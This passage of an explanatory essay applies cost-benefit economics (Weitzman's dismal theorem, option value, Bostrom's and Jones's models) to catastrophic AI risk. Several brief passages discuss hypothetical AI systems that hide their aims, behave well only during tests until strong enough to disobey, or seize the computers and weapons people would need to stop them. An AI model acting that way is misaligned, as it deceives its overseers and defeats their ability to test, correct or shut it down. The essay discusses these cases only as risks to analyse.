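William Nordhaus, the economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, was Weitzman's main critic. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem's conditions were limited and did not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used the example of a building code that plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years by requiring buildings to be at least 100 metres from a fault. Planners can ignore the tail if the required distance stays at about 100 metres for ever rarer earthquakes, but no best policy exists if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres. The dismal theorem describes the second case, and Nordhaus doubted that anyone had found a real example of it.

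Nordhaus tested the idea on economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. As in the small version above, he fitted a power of *c* to the chance that a country's output per person would fall below a fraction *c* of its earlier level. The exponents ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, with lower exponents meaning fatter tails. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, average marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, higher than economists normally observe.

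Nordhaus's threshold looks too high. If the probability that consumption falls below *c* is proportional to a power of *c*, average marginal utility is infinite when risk aversion is at least as large as the exponent, so an exponent of 3 requires a risk aversion of only 3. For falls in output of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimated an exponent of about 2.4, not far above the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman considered plausible. That estimate is very uncertain, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The historical record therefore does not meet the theorem's condition, but the margin is smaller than Nordhaus suggested. The record also covers only countries that could trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

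Nordhaus also argued that scientists can put an upper limit on the scale parameter. Using 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data, he estimated that climate sensitivity is at most about 12°C. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature does not limit the harm. Millner agreed, and criticized standard damage formulas for leaving some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

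Millner was less sure about the prior. Weitzman's choice expresses complete ignorance of the scale parameter, but statisticians have more than one way to express ignorance. The principle of maximum entropy, an equally respectable rule, gives a prior that makes the tail thin. If one reasonable way to express ignorance gives a finite answer and another gives an infinite one, the fat tail is partly an assumption.

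In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) tried to shift the burden of proof to those who use thin-tailed models, arguing that they are claiming to know the probabilities of extreme events that nobody has observed. He imagined a policymaker who thinks his fat-tailed model and a critic's thin-tailed model are equally likely to be right. He argued that the policymaker should lean towards the fat-tailed model, for the same reason that a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance should not decide by tossing a coin.

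### The asteroid objection

One of Nordhaus's objections was to Weitzman's utility function, which treats the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. This implies that people should pay almost any price to make that loss slightly less likely. Nordhaus imagined a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's function, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 billion, or far smaller. The columnist Ronald Bailey reported the same objection in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, with a chance of one in 100 billion, and observed that people do not spend such sums on such remote dangers.

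Weitzman accepted that nobody would or should pay an infinite amount. He took the infinity as a warning that the answer depends on how the analysis treats extreme outcomes, and he argued that this remains true after an economist caps the loss to make the amount finite. Nordhaus had also predicted that people who took the theorem seriously would be paralyzed by an endless number of possible disasters. Weitzman replied that there were only about half a dozen serious candidates and that some worried him much less than others. Asteroids, for example, worried him less because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions.

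Low spending on asteroid defence is weaker evidence of what society wants than it appears. Millner constructed a population in which everyone regards total ruin as a finite loss, but a small minority is extremely averse to risk. When he added up everyone's welfare, the total could still be infinitely bad. The few officials who set an asteroid budget may include nobody from that minority. However, Millner's result does not make $10 trillion a sensible price for removing a one in 100 billion risk.

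### Capping the loss

The obvious remedy is to cap the loss by giving civilization a very large but finite value. Weitzman did this by starting from the value of a statistical life, which he put at about 100 times a person's annual consumption. He thought the value of civilization per person might be far higher, and used 1,000 times annual consumption as an example. With a risk aversion of 2, these two caps are equivalent to assuming that consumption never falls below about 1% and 0.1% of today's level, respectively.

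The cap makes it possible to calculate a sensible payment. If *q* is the probability of a catastrophe that ends all life and *V* is the cap as a multiple of annual consumption, Weitzman's equations imply that removing the risk is worth a share *qV*/(1 + *qV*) of consumption. The table applies this formula.

| Probability of catastrophe | *V* = 100 | *V* = 1,000 | *V* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
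| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.000001% | 0.00001% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example. The asteroid objection fails in the bottom row, because justifying a sacrifice of even 10% of consumption against a risk of one in 100 billion would require a cap of about 11 billion times annual consumption. But Weitzman doubted that anyone could know the cap to within a factor of ten, and in the top row an error of that size can change the recommended sacrifice from a third of consumption to five-sixths.

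With a cap, cost-benefit analysis works again, because sufficiently improbable dangers no longer dominate the result. Anyone who adopts one therefore gives up the claim that catastrophe is beyond all calculation. But defenders of cost-benefit analysis have to admit that, for more probable risks, the result depends on a value that nobody can infer from markets or surveys.

The economist Robert Pindyck capped marginal utility directly. According to Millner, Pindyck showed that a fat tail can then be preferable to a thin one, depending on where the cap is. Weitzman's climate figures illustrate how this can happen. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 29% under the thin-tailed distribution and 25% under the fat-tailed one. For at least 10°C, the chances are 0.1% and 3.2%. But if the cap makes all warming above 5°C equally bad, the thin-tailed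 distribution is worse because it gives a higher chance of passing 5°C.

Millner preferred a smooth utility function to a sudden cut-off. His function has a parameter that limits how bad the loss of all consumption can be. In his example, raising the parameter from 0.001 to 1 changed the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further made little difference. He also cited a proof by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky that, when utility has a limit, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which policy is best. He concluded that any limit, however large, prevents the theorem from undermining policy choice. This conclusion is too strong, because the proof shows only that some probability is small enough to ignore, and a very large limit can make that probability smaller than any that matters in practice.

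Weitzman's later statements were more moderate. In his reply to Nordhaus, he claimed a middle position between abandoning cost-benefit analysis and carrying on as usual. He advised economists to try many assumptions about extreme losses and respect any conclusion that holds under all of them. In 2011 he conceded that fat-tailed temperatures alone do not make extreme climate change important in the calculations. The damage from high temperatures must also be much worse than in standard models, which put the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19% of output. In *Climate Change*, an essay adapted from their 2015 book, Wagner and Weitzman called cost-benefit analysis important but possibly inadequate on its own. This was mostly a change of emphasis, because Weitzman had already warned in the 2009 paper against being so awed by the theorem that one gives up the analysis altogether.

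### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a more general form of the asteroid objection. Suppose an unarmed stranger demands $100 and threatens to cause a disaster by magic if he does not get it. His victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can. If he threatens $1 quadrillion of damage, the expected loss is $1,000, so paying him appears worthwhile. If the victim lowers the probability to one in a quadrillion, the stranger can restore the expected loss by threatening a thousand times as much damage. Because anyone can easily invent a larger disaster, a person who follows the calculation would hand over everything to whoever threatened the largest one.

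One way for the victim to resist the threat is to insist that larger claims are less believable, and that their probability falls faster than the threatened damage grows. This assumes a thin tail, which is often reasonable for threats made by strangers but is hard to prove as a general rule, for the reasons Weitzman gave.

The other is bounded utility, a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. If the victim values the worst possible loss at $600 trillion, Posner's minimum for human extinction, she can keep her $100 as long as she puts the chance that the threat is real below one in 6 trillion. Adding more victims or universes to the story no longer helps the stranger. The mathematician Karl Menger made a related case in 1934. As Millner recounts, he showed that any unbounded utility function produces a version of the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with modest likely winnings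 appears to be worth an infinite stake.

If utility is bounded, then near the limit a disaster a thousand times larger counts as hardly any worse, which seems wrong if the extra victims are as real as the others. Most people would still find this easier to accept than paying Pascal's mugger.

Weitzman's argument about the two experts can be abused in the same way. He gave his fat-tailed model a 50% chance of being right, but the result doesn't depend on that figure. In the small version above, suppose the *c*² distribution has a one in a million chance of being correct and the *c*⁴ distribution is correct otherwise. The average still grows without limit as the floor falls. Without a cap, anyone can therefore dictate the policy by proposing a sufficiently fat tail, even if almost nobody believes it.

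Critics sometimes dismiss warnings about AI as a Pascal's mugging, which is fair when a warning relies on a tiny, invented probability and an astronomical loss. The objection does not apply when the probability is substantial, because a finite loss is then enough to justify large precautions.

### Whether extinction is an unbounded loss

The infinity in Weitzman's argument comes from people surviving with almost nothing, not from extinction. Marginal utility measures how much a person would gain from an extra unit of consumption, and after extinction nobody is left to consume it. Millner criticized both sides of the debate for describing consumption falling towards zero without mentioning population, even though nearly everyone would have died before consumption fell that far.

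He recommended critical-level utilitarianism, which values a population by subtracting a fixed critical level from its members' average utility and multiplying the result by the number of people. An empty world scores zero, so the loss from extinction is exactly the value that the lost people would have had, which is finite if their number and their utility are finite. A world of miserable survivors could score below zero, making it worse than an empty one.

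Even the finite loss is enormous. Valuing each of about 8 billion lives at $6.4 million, the figure Mueller and Stewart used for Americans, gives a loss of roughly $51 quadrillion, or 85 times Posner's minimum. The American figure is too high for most of the world, but the calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Including another hundred generations of the same size would multiply the loss by about a hundred.

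The loss is unbounded only if the number of possible future people has no limit or if each life can have unlimited value. The first assumption conflicts with the finite resources people could ever reach, and the second leads back to Pascal's mugging. It is therefore more defensible to treat the loss as very large but finite. Expected-loss reasoning then remains usable, but the analyst has to state how many future people to count and how much weight to give them, because that choice can change the answer more than any new evidence about the risk.

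### Several catastrophes at once

Even when losses are finite, an analyst cannot judge each catastrophe separately and add up the results. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that the usual rule, to prevent a catastrophe whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, can fail when society faces several. For example, if preventing each of five catastrophes passes this test on its own, it may still be best to prevent only three.

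Suppose five independent threats each have a 1 in 200 chance of ending civilization, and the cap is 100 times annual consumption. Under Weitzman's utility function, removing any one threat is worth up to 33% of consumption. If each removal costs 25% of remaining consumption, every project passes the cost-benefit test on its own.

On a scale where survival at today's consumption is worth 100, removing a threat adds about 0.5. Paying for the first project subtracts 0.33, because people can give up a quarter of today's consumption fairly easily. Paying for the second subtracts 0.44, because people are already poorer, and paying for the third subtracts 0.59, more than the project adds. The best plan is to remove two of the five threats. Removing all five would leave people with 24% of today's consumption and would be worse than removing none.

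Considering each danger alone is a problem only when the projects to avert them are expensive enough to make society noticeably poorer. Five projects that each cost 0.1% of consumption would all be worth doing. But large projects for AI safety compete for money with those for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, so anyone who considers AI alone will overestimate how much to spend on it if the other dangers also deserve large sums. The dismal theorem is also limited as a guide to action, because society cannot spend most of its income on each of Weitzman's half-dozen threats.

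### Applying the argument to AI

Weitzman and Nordhaus both mentioned AI, but neither analysed it. Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" with asteroids and financial crises among the rare events that deserve careful attention, but he denied that anyone had yet shown that the theorem's conditions hold. Weitzman thought each serious candidate might deserve its own analysis, though he found climate change the most worrying.

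Weitzman's reasons for that ranking would now count against AI. He was less afraid of genetically modified crops because evolution had already tried countless combinations of genes without producing an unstoppable weed, and of asteroids because of the record of past collisions. There is no comparable reassurance about AI, because nature has not tested machines that can outthink people and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency or size. Someone who accepts his case for treating the climate as fat-tailed will find it hard to explain why AI should be treated differently.

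The mathematics is harder to transfer to AI. For the climate, Weitzman had 22 published studies of a measurable quantity that multiplies an input. Nobody has identified an equivalent for AI, such as a number that converts computing power into harm. Millner doubted that a scale parameter was the right description even of future consumption, where economists have long records. Without such a parameter, the theorem shows what would follow if AI losses had a fat tail, but not that they have one.

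Researchers who apply cost-benefit reasoning to AI mostly avoid infinite expected losses by treating extinction as a finite loss. Phillips-Robins does this, and so does the economist Charles Jones, who has estimated how much to spend on reducing the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Large benefits as an opposite tail

AI might also bring enormous benefits, so an analyst who includes only the bad tail partly prejudges the answer. Weitzman admitted that he concentrated on what might go wrong, which he compared to a stress test. If the possible gains and losses are both unbounded and have fat enough tails, the average is undefined rather than infinitely bad, and the calculation supports neither racing ahead nor stopping.

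Risk aversion breaks this tie when the benefit is greater wealth. In Weitzman's function with a cap of 100, survival at today's consumption is worth 100 and survival with infinite consumption is worth 101. Someone with these preferences would accept at most a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. With a cap of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. No amount of economic growth could produce an upside tail large enough to offset a serious chance of extinction.

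Longer lives are different because they add years of life, which extinction takes away. Suppose AI could double everyone's remaining years at today's standard of living. Survival would then be worth 200 instead of 100, and a person who cared only about the expected total for people now alive would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. Counting future generations lowers that limit sharply, because extinction would prevent them from ever living and they would gain nothing from longer lives for people alive today.

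Like the maxmin rule, the dismal theorem doesn't help when acting and not acting both have fat tails of bad outcomes. A country that holds back AI might fail to stop a pandemic that a better system would have contained. Weitzman raised the same difficulty about remedies for climate change, since nuclear power and deliberate cooling of the atmosphere could also go disastrously wrong.

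## Choices that cannot be reversed or repeated

The dispute over fat tails is about how large a loss might be, but a loss can also be final, which creates two problems for an expected-loss calculation. First, someone who makes an irreversible choice cannot use later information to change it. Second, someone who repeatedly takes a small risk of a final loss will probably suffer it eventually.

### The value of waiting

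In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a simple expected-value calculation undervalues waiting when a choice cannot be undone and the decision-maker will learn more later. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing wild land, but their reasoning also fits an AI company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

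Suppose that publishing would bring $10 million of benefit this year. From next year it would bring another $100 million if the model is safe, but cause $300 million of harm if criminals can exploit it. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is safe. On a simple calculation, publishing now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or $30 million. Waiting a year appears to be worth only $20 million, because the company loses the first year's benefit.

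Suppose a test will show within the year whether the model is safe. A company that waits can publish only if the result is good, which is worth 0.8 × 100, or $80 million. The extra $60 million over publishing immediately is option value, the value of information to someone who can still act on it. Waiting is better only because publication is permanent. If the company could withdraw a published model, it would do better to publish at once and withdraw it after a bad result, which would be worth $90 million.

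This is still cost-benefit analysis, with finite losses and a company that is indifferent to risk, but the analyst compares whole plans instead of single actions. By the same calculation, the company should publish now rather than wait if the first year's benefit is more than $60 million, or if the test catches fewer than one in six dangerous models (assuming it never fails a safe one).

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, applies the idea to governments. They contend that for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible, the case for radical efforts to keep options open is "overwhelmingly strong". The example supports a weaker conclusion, because an option is worth preserving only if useful information will arrive and somebody will act on it.

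### Precautions that cannot be undone

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turned option value into a principle for regulators. When they do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, but no more than that ability is worth. In the publishing example, the company should pay at most $50 million to keep its choice open, the difference between $80 million and $30 million.

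Sunstein added a separate principle for catastrophes, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case. Two of his reasons are that people underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe and that politicians put off precautions whose benefits come much later. Both are reasons to calculate expected loss properly. As in his work on probability neglect, he departs from expected loss only when nobody can assign probabilities.

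He also pointed out that precautions can be irreversible. A company that installs equipment to control a pollutant cannot get its money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. If a country closes its nuclear power stations and burns coal instead, it cannot undo the early deaths that the smoke causes. Option value can therefore count for or against a precaution, depending on which mistake would be harder to correct.

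Every loss is in some sense permanent because time runs in one direction, so calling a loss "irreversible" explains little by itself. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguished the value of staying flexible from the loss of something unique. Money spent on a needless precaution is gone, but it can be replaced with other money, unlike an extinct species. Delaying AI would cause both replaceable and irreplaceable losses, because companies would lose profits and patients might die.

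### Adopting a risky technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) present the most developed model of this trade-off for AI. They assume that a new technology improves faster than the old one but might be capable of causing a disaster through misuse. If a disaster happens, the damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity, and some of the sectors that use it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. A planner decides when each sector should adopt the new technology.

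An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition for adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024). Suppose a sector can produce 100 a year with the new technology or 80 with the old, so adopting gains it 20. After a disaster, the new technology would do 130 of damage a year. A sector that could not switch back would then have a net loss of 30 a year and would also forgo the 80 it could have produced with the old technology. If the new technology grows at 3% a year, the old one grows at 1% and the planner discounts the future at 5%, those two losses have present values of 1,500 and 2,000, or 3,500 in total. With a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, the expected loss from a year's use is 17.5. This is less than the gain of 20, so the sector should adopt.

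If the new technology grows at 4% instead, the first loss doubles to 3,000, the expected loss rises to 25, and the sector should wait. Faster progress can therefore justify slower adoption, which Acemoglu and Lensman call paradoxical. If several years without a disaster then halved the estimated chance of one, the expected loss would fall to 12.5 and the sector should go ahead. The best adoption path is gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

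Companies will adopt AI too early if other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but generally cannot fully correct this, because the danger differs by sector. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy might be to combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular uses.

The paradox arises only when the damage is larger than the sector's output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth makes being trapped less harmful and favours adoption. The case for waiting also depends on people learning about the danger simply because time passes. If they can learn only by using the technology, they learn more from a small trial than from a delay. The model applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a disaster that society survives, so it does not describe extinction, and sectors that are not trapped can return to the old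 technology.

### Small risks taken many times

A 0.1% yearly chance of disaster adds up to about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the risk each time and *n* is the number of times the risk is taken. With AI, the risk might come with each new model instead of each year. If ten companies each released five models a year, and every release had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within a decade would be 39%.

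Averages can hide this accumulation. Suppose a bet triples a gambler's money nine times in ten and otherwise takes all of it. The average return is 170% a round. If each gambler in a large crowd bet everything for 20 rounds, their average fortune would grow to more than 400 million times its starting size, but about 88% of them would be bankrupt. A society that can fail only once is in the position of a single gambler, because it cannot offset its own ruin with the winnings of others.

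Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base a strict rule on this problem in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that nothing can leave. Because the harm lasts forever, they count it as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Like other strong versions of the Precautionary Principle, their rule requires the proposer to prove safety, in this case with near-certainty. They would treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable", which is worst-case thinking.

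But they apply the rule much more narrowly than Cheney did, only to harm that could spread through a connected system and destroy it permanently, and they accept cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They would restrict genetically modified crops severely, because they think the harm could spread worldwide, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy limited and better understood. An AI model that runs in many countries at once could easily fall under the rule.

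Parrott Lab, a crop research group at the University of Georgia, objects that the argument about crops ignores biological constraints. By the lab's account, the argument requires modified genes to spread until one crop feeds the world, and a new disease to then destroy that crop. Biologists would have to judge whether that could happen, because it can't be worked out from the mathematics of ruin. Nor can the mathematics be used to work out whether an AI system could cause extinction by any proposed route.

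The argument that repeated exposure makes ruin certain also depends on the risk not shrinking quickly. If a yearly risk of 0.1% fell by 5% every year, the total chance of ruin over all future time would be only about 2%. Repeated exposure is therefore a strong reason to keep reducing the risk.

If ruin is treated as an infinite loss, there is no way to choose between two policies that both carry some risk of it. Maxmin and the dismal theorem have the same problem. Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis over natural hazards by treating the probability that they cause ruin as practically zero, because life has survived them for billions of years. That is sensible, but it relies on a probability, as Phillips-Robins said any limited form of precaution must.

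Their warning against approving risks one at a time is sound even if the loss from a catastrophe is finite. An analyst can follow it by estimating the risk of a whole series of releases and counting everything a catastrophe would destroy, including the benefits of later releases.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about advanced AI, argues that humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a dangerously capable system. He made the argument in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) and, with Nate Soares, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Researchers can recover from mistakes with systems too weak to overpower people, but a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could kill everyone or stop anyone from correcting it. Methods developed on weak systems would therefore have to work the first time on a strong one. Testing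 could not confirm beforehand that they would, because a weak system cannot show how it would act if it had more power.

In terms of the publishing example, Yudkowsky and Soares believe the available tests would catch too few dangerous systems. If they are right, a short pause for testing would have little option value, which helps explain why they want a global ban with no fixed end.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Electric motors barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.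 Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by crashing.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that failures will appear first in less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it long before anyone gave it serious responsibilities. This is a good answer to fears about a system that misunderstands its instructions, but a weaker one to fears about a system that understands them and behaves well until it is strong enough to disobey them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and add safeguards outside the model. None of these defences is certain to work against a system more capable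 than any developers have examined.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports both sides of the argument. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The failure was discovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after the tool had passed its tests and been used on patients.

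They also argue that the risks arise mainly in deployment, not development. The AI incidents of 2026 were recoverable, which fits their view, but some began during testing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it safely without aligning it.

A failure is one-shot only if it leaves nobody able to correct it and no smaller failure has already shown how to prevent it. A system that seized the computers, weapons and institutions people needed to stop it could cause such a failure. A power cut across a dozen countries would not be one-shot, because the operators could replace the faulty model and learn from the disaster. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but the developer can still build the next model differently. Slow progress makes a one-shot failure less likely by giving people more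 time to notice problems, but it does not rule one out. A system's abilities could grow gradually while it concealed its aims, so people might see no failure until one they could not correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on cost-benefit analysis either. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning, and they favour policies that would help no matter which view of AI is right, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. In a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

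Resilience, like Mueller and Stewart's audit, assumes that society recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to promote open models cautiously, though they admit this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course, but no government can recall model weights that people have already copied.

### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient is already dying. The paper assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by cutting everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence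 raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

That figure compares launching now with never launching, and Bostrom does not offer it as an acceptable risk. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, since nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation.

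Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He finds little reason for a long wait if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting barely reduces it. He expects the fastest progress just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore often favours developing such a system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

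Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a life expectancy of 40 years and a constant risk of death, which implies that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people alive today are not yet old. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay has to lower it by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile on Bostrom's assumption, but by only about 0.6 points at the real death rate.

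Leaving out future generations matters even more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, though he told a reader that he would not endorse this view all things considered. If extinction would also prevent another hundred generations of the same size from living equally long lives, cutting the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points would be enough to justify a year's delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

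A pause could also fail in ways that are hard to reverse. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries, that enforcement might require permanent surveillance, or that a temporary ban might never end. Faster computers might also accumulate during a pause and make progress more abrupt once it ended. He assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, but a pause that led to them would be the kind of irreversible precaution Sunstein had in mind.

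In his last model, Bostrom replaces the fixed delay with repeated tests. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. This is the option-value argument again, and he accepts that it works only if decision-makers let the results change their plans. He also assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A dangerous system that behaved well only during tests would keep passing, so its developers would launch it early.

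## How much cost-benefit models would spend to avert AI catastrophe

Bostrom compared lives lost to delay with lives lost to catastrophe. Economists can also compare lives with money, using the value of a statistical life that Mueller and Stewart applied to road deaths. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this ordinary cost-benefit analysis to AI. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

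### What removing a 1% risk is worth

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). Removing a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000 per person.

The $100,000 is a total based on the value of a person's whole remaining life, perhaps 40 years. A society that expected the danger within 20 years could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 a person each year.

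For large risks, the multiplication gives amounts that few people could pay. Removing a 50% risk, for example, would be worth $5 million a person. Jones's model avoids this problem because each additional dollar of spending reduces people's well-being more as they have less left to consume.

Jones also points to Covid-19, which by his rough measure killed about 0.3% of the people it infected or threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity. The comparison shows that a rich country will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size, but it doesn't show that those sacrifices are justified, and Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

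### Jones's model

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or does not. If people have spent *n* years' worth of GDP on safety in total, the risk is

Risk = *R* × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^*n*]

Here *R* is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. If ξ is 50%, spending one year's GDP halves the removable risk, and spending another year's GDP halves what remains of it. As in Gordon and Loeb's model, people should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety.

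| Assumption | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (*R*) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the central values, Jones found that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations and was at least 1% in 65% of them.

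The best spend was zero in 33% of cases. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, either because the risk is very low or because money does little to reduce it. In Jones's calculation, the best spend falls to zero if the central risk is cut from 1% to 0.1%, or if the money is five times less effective. The best spend can also fall when spending is very effective, because less is needed. Raising ξ, which measures effectiveness, from 50% to 80% reduces the best spend from 15.8% to 12.5%.

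### Counting all ten years of cost

The central result fails a cost-benefit check in dollars. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, from which these figures come. People in the model give up consumption in each of ten years, but the equation for the best spend appears to count the sacrifice as if it lasted one year. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten:

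| Case | Best yearly spend in Jones's draft | Best yearly spend with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% risk | Not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | Not reported | 15.8% |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

After the correction, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, if the other central values stay the same. None of the simulations in Jones's main set has a risk above 2%, so the optimal spending in most of them would be zero.

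Jones's broader conclusion is still correct for higher risks. In a survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Other forecasters disagree sharply, but anyone who accepts even the lower figure, along with his other assumptions, should favour spending about 8% of GDP. The case for this extraordinary precaution rests on multiplying probabilities by finite losses, without any worst-case rule.

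How much the spending would reduce the risk is a guess. Jones's central values imply that the first $1 billion spent in the United States would lower the risk by about one in 8 million. For a population of 340 million, that spending would break even if it lowered the risk by about one in 3.4 million. No experiment could distinguish between reductions this small, but the difference determines whether the best budget is zero. The formula also assumes that the hundredth billion dollars reduces the risk almost as much as the first. If a few cheap measures would remove much of the risk, a modest budget could be well worth its cost even when a budget of 1% of GDP is not.

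### Counting future generations

Jones's main estimate counts only people who are alive now. In one variant, he adds a single future generation as large as today's population and values each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. With the costs corrected, this raises optimal spending against a 1% risk from zero to 4.9% of GDP. Adding a hundred such generations would raise it to about 49%.

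The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the largest of these sums. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argued that saving humanity this century is worth much less if some other disaster will probably destroy it later. If every century carries a 20% chance of extinction, humanity would survive four centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the chance is 1%, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so making one century completely safe is no more valuable when every century is more dangerous.

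The value is astronomical only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect this. His argument is a strong objection to counting trillions of future people, but it hardly affects Jones's variant, because even with a 20% risk every century, humanity's expected future is much longer than one generation.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

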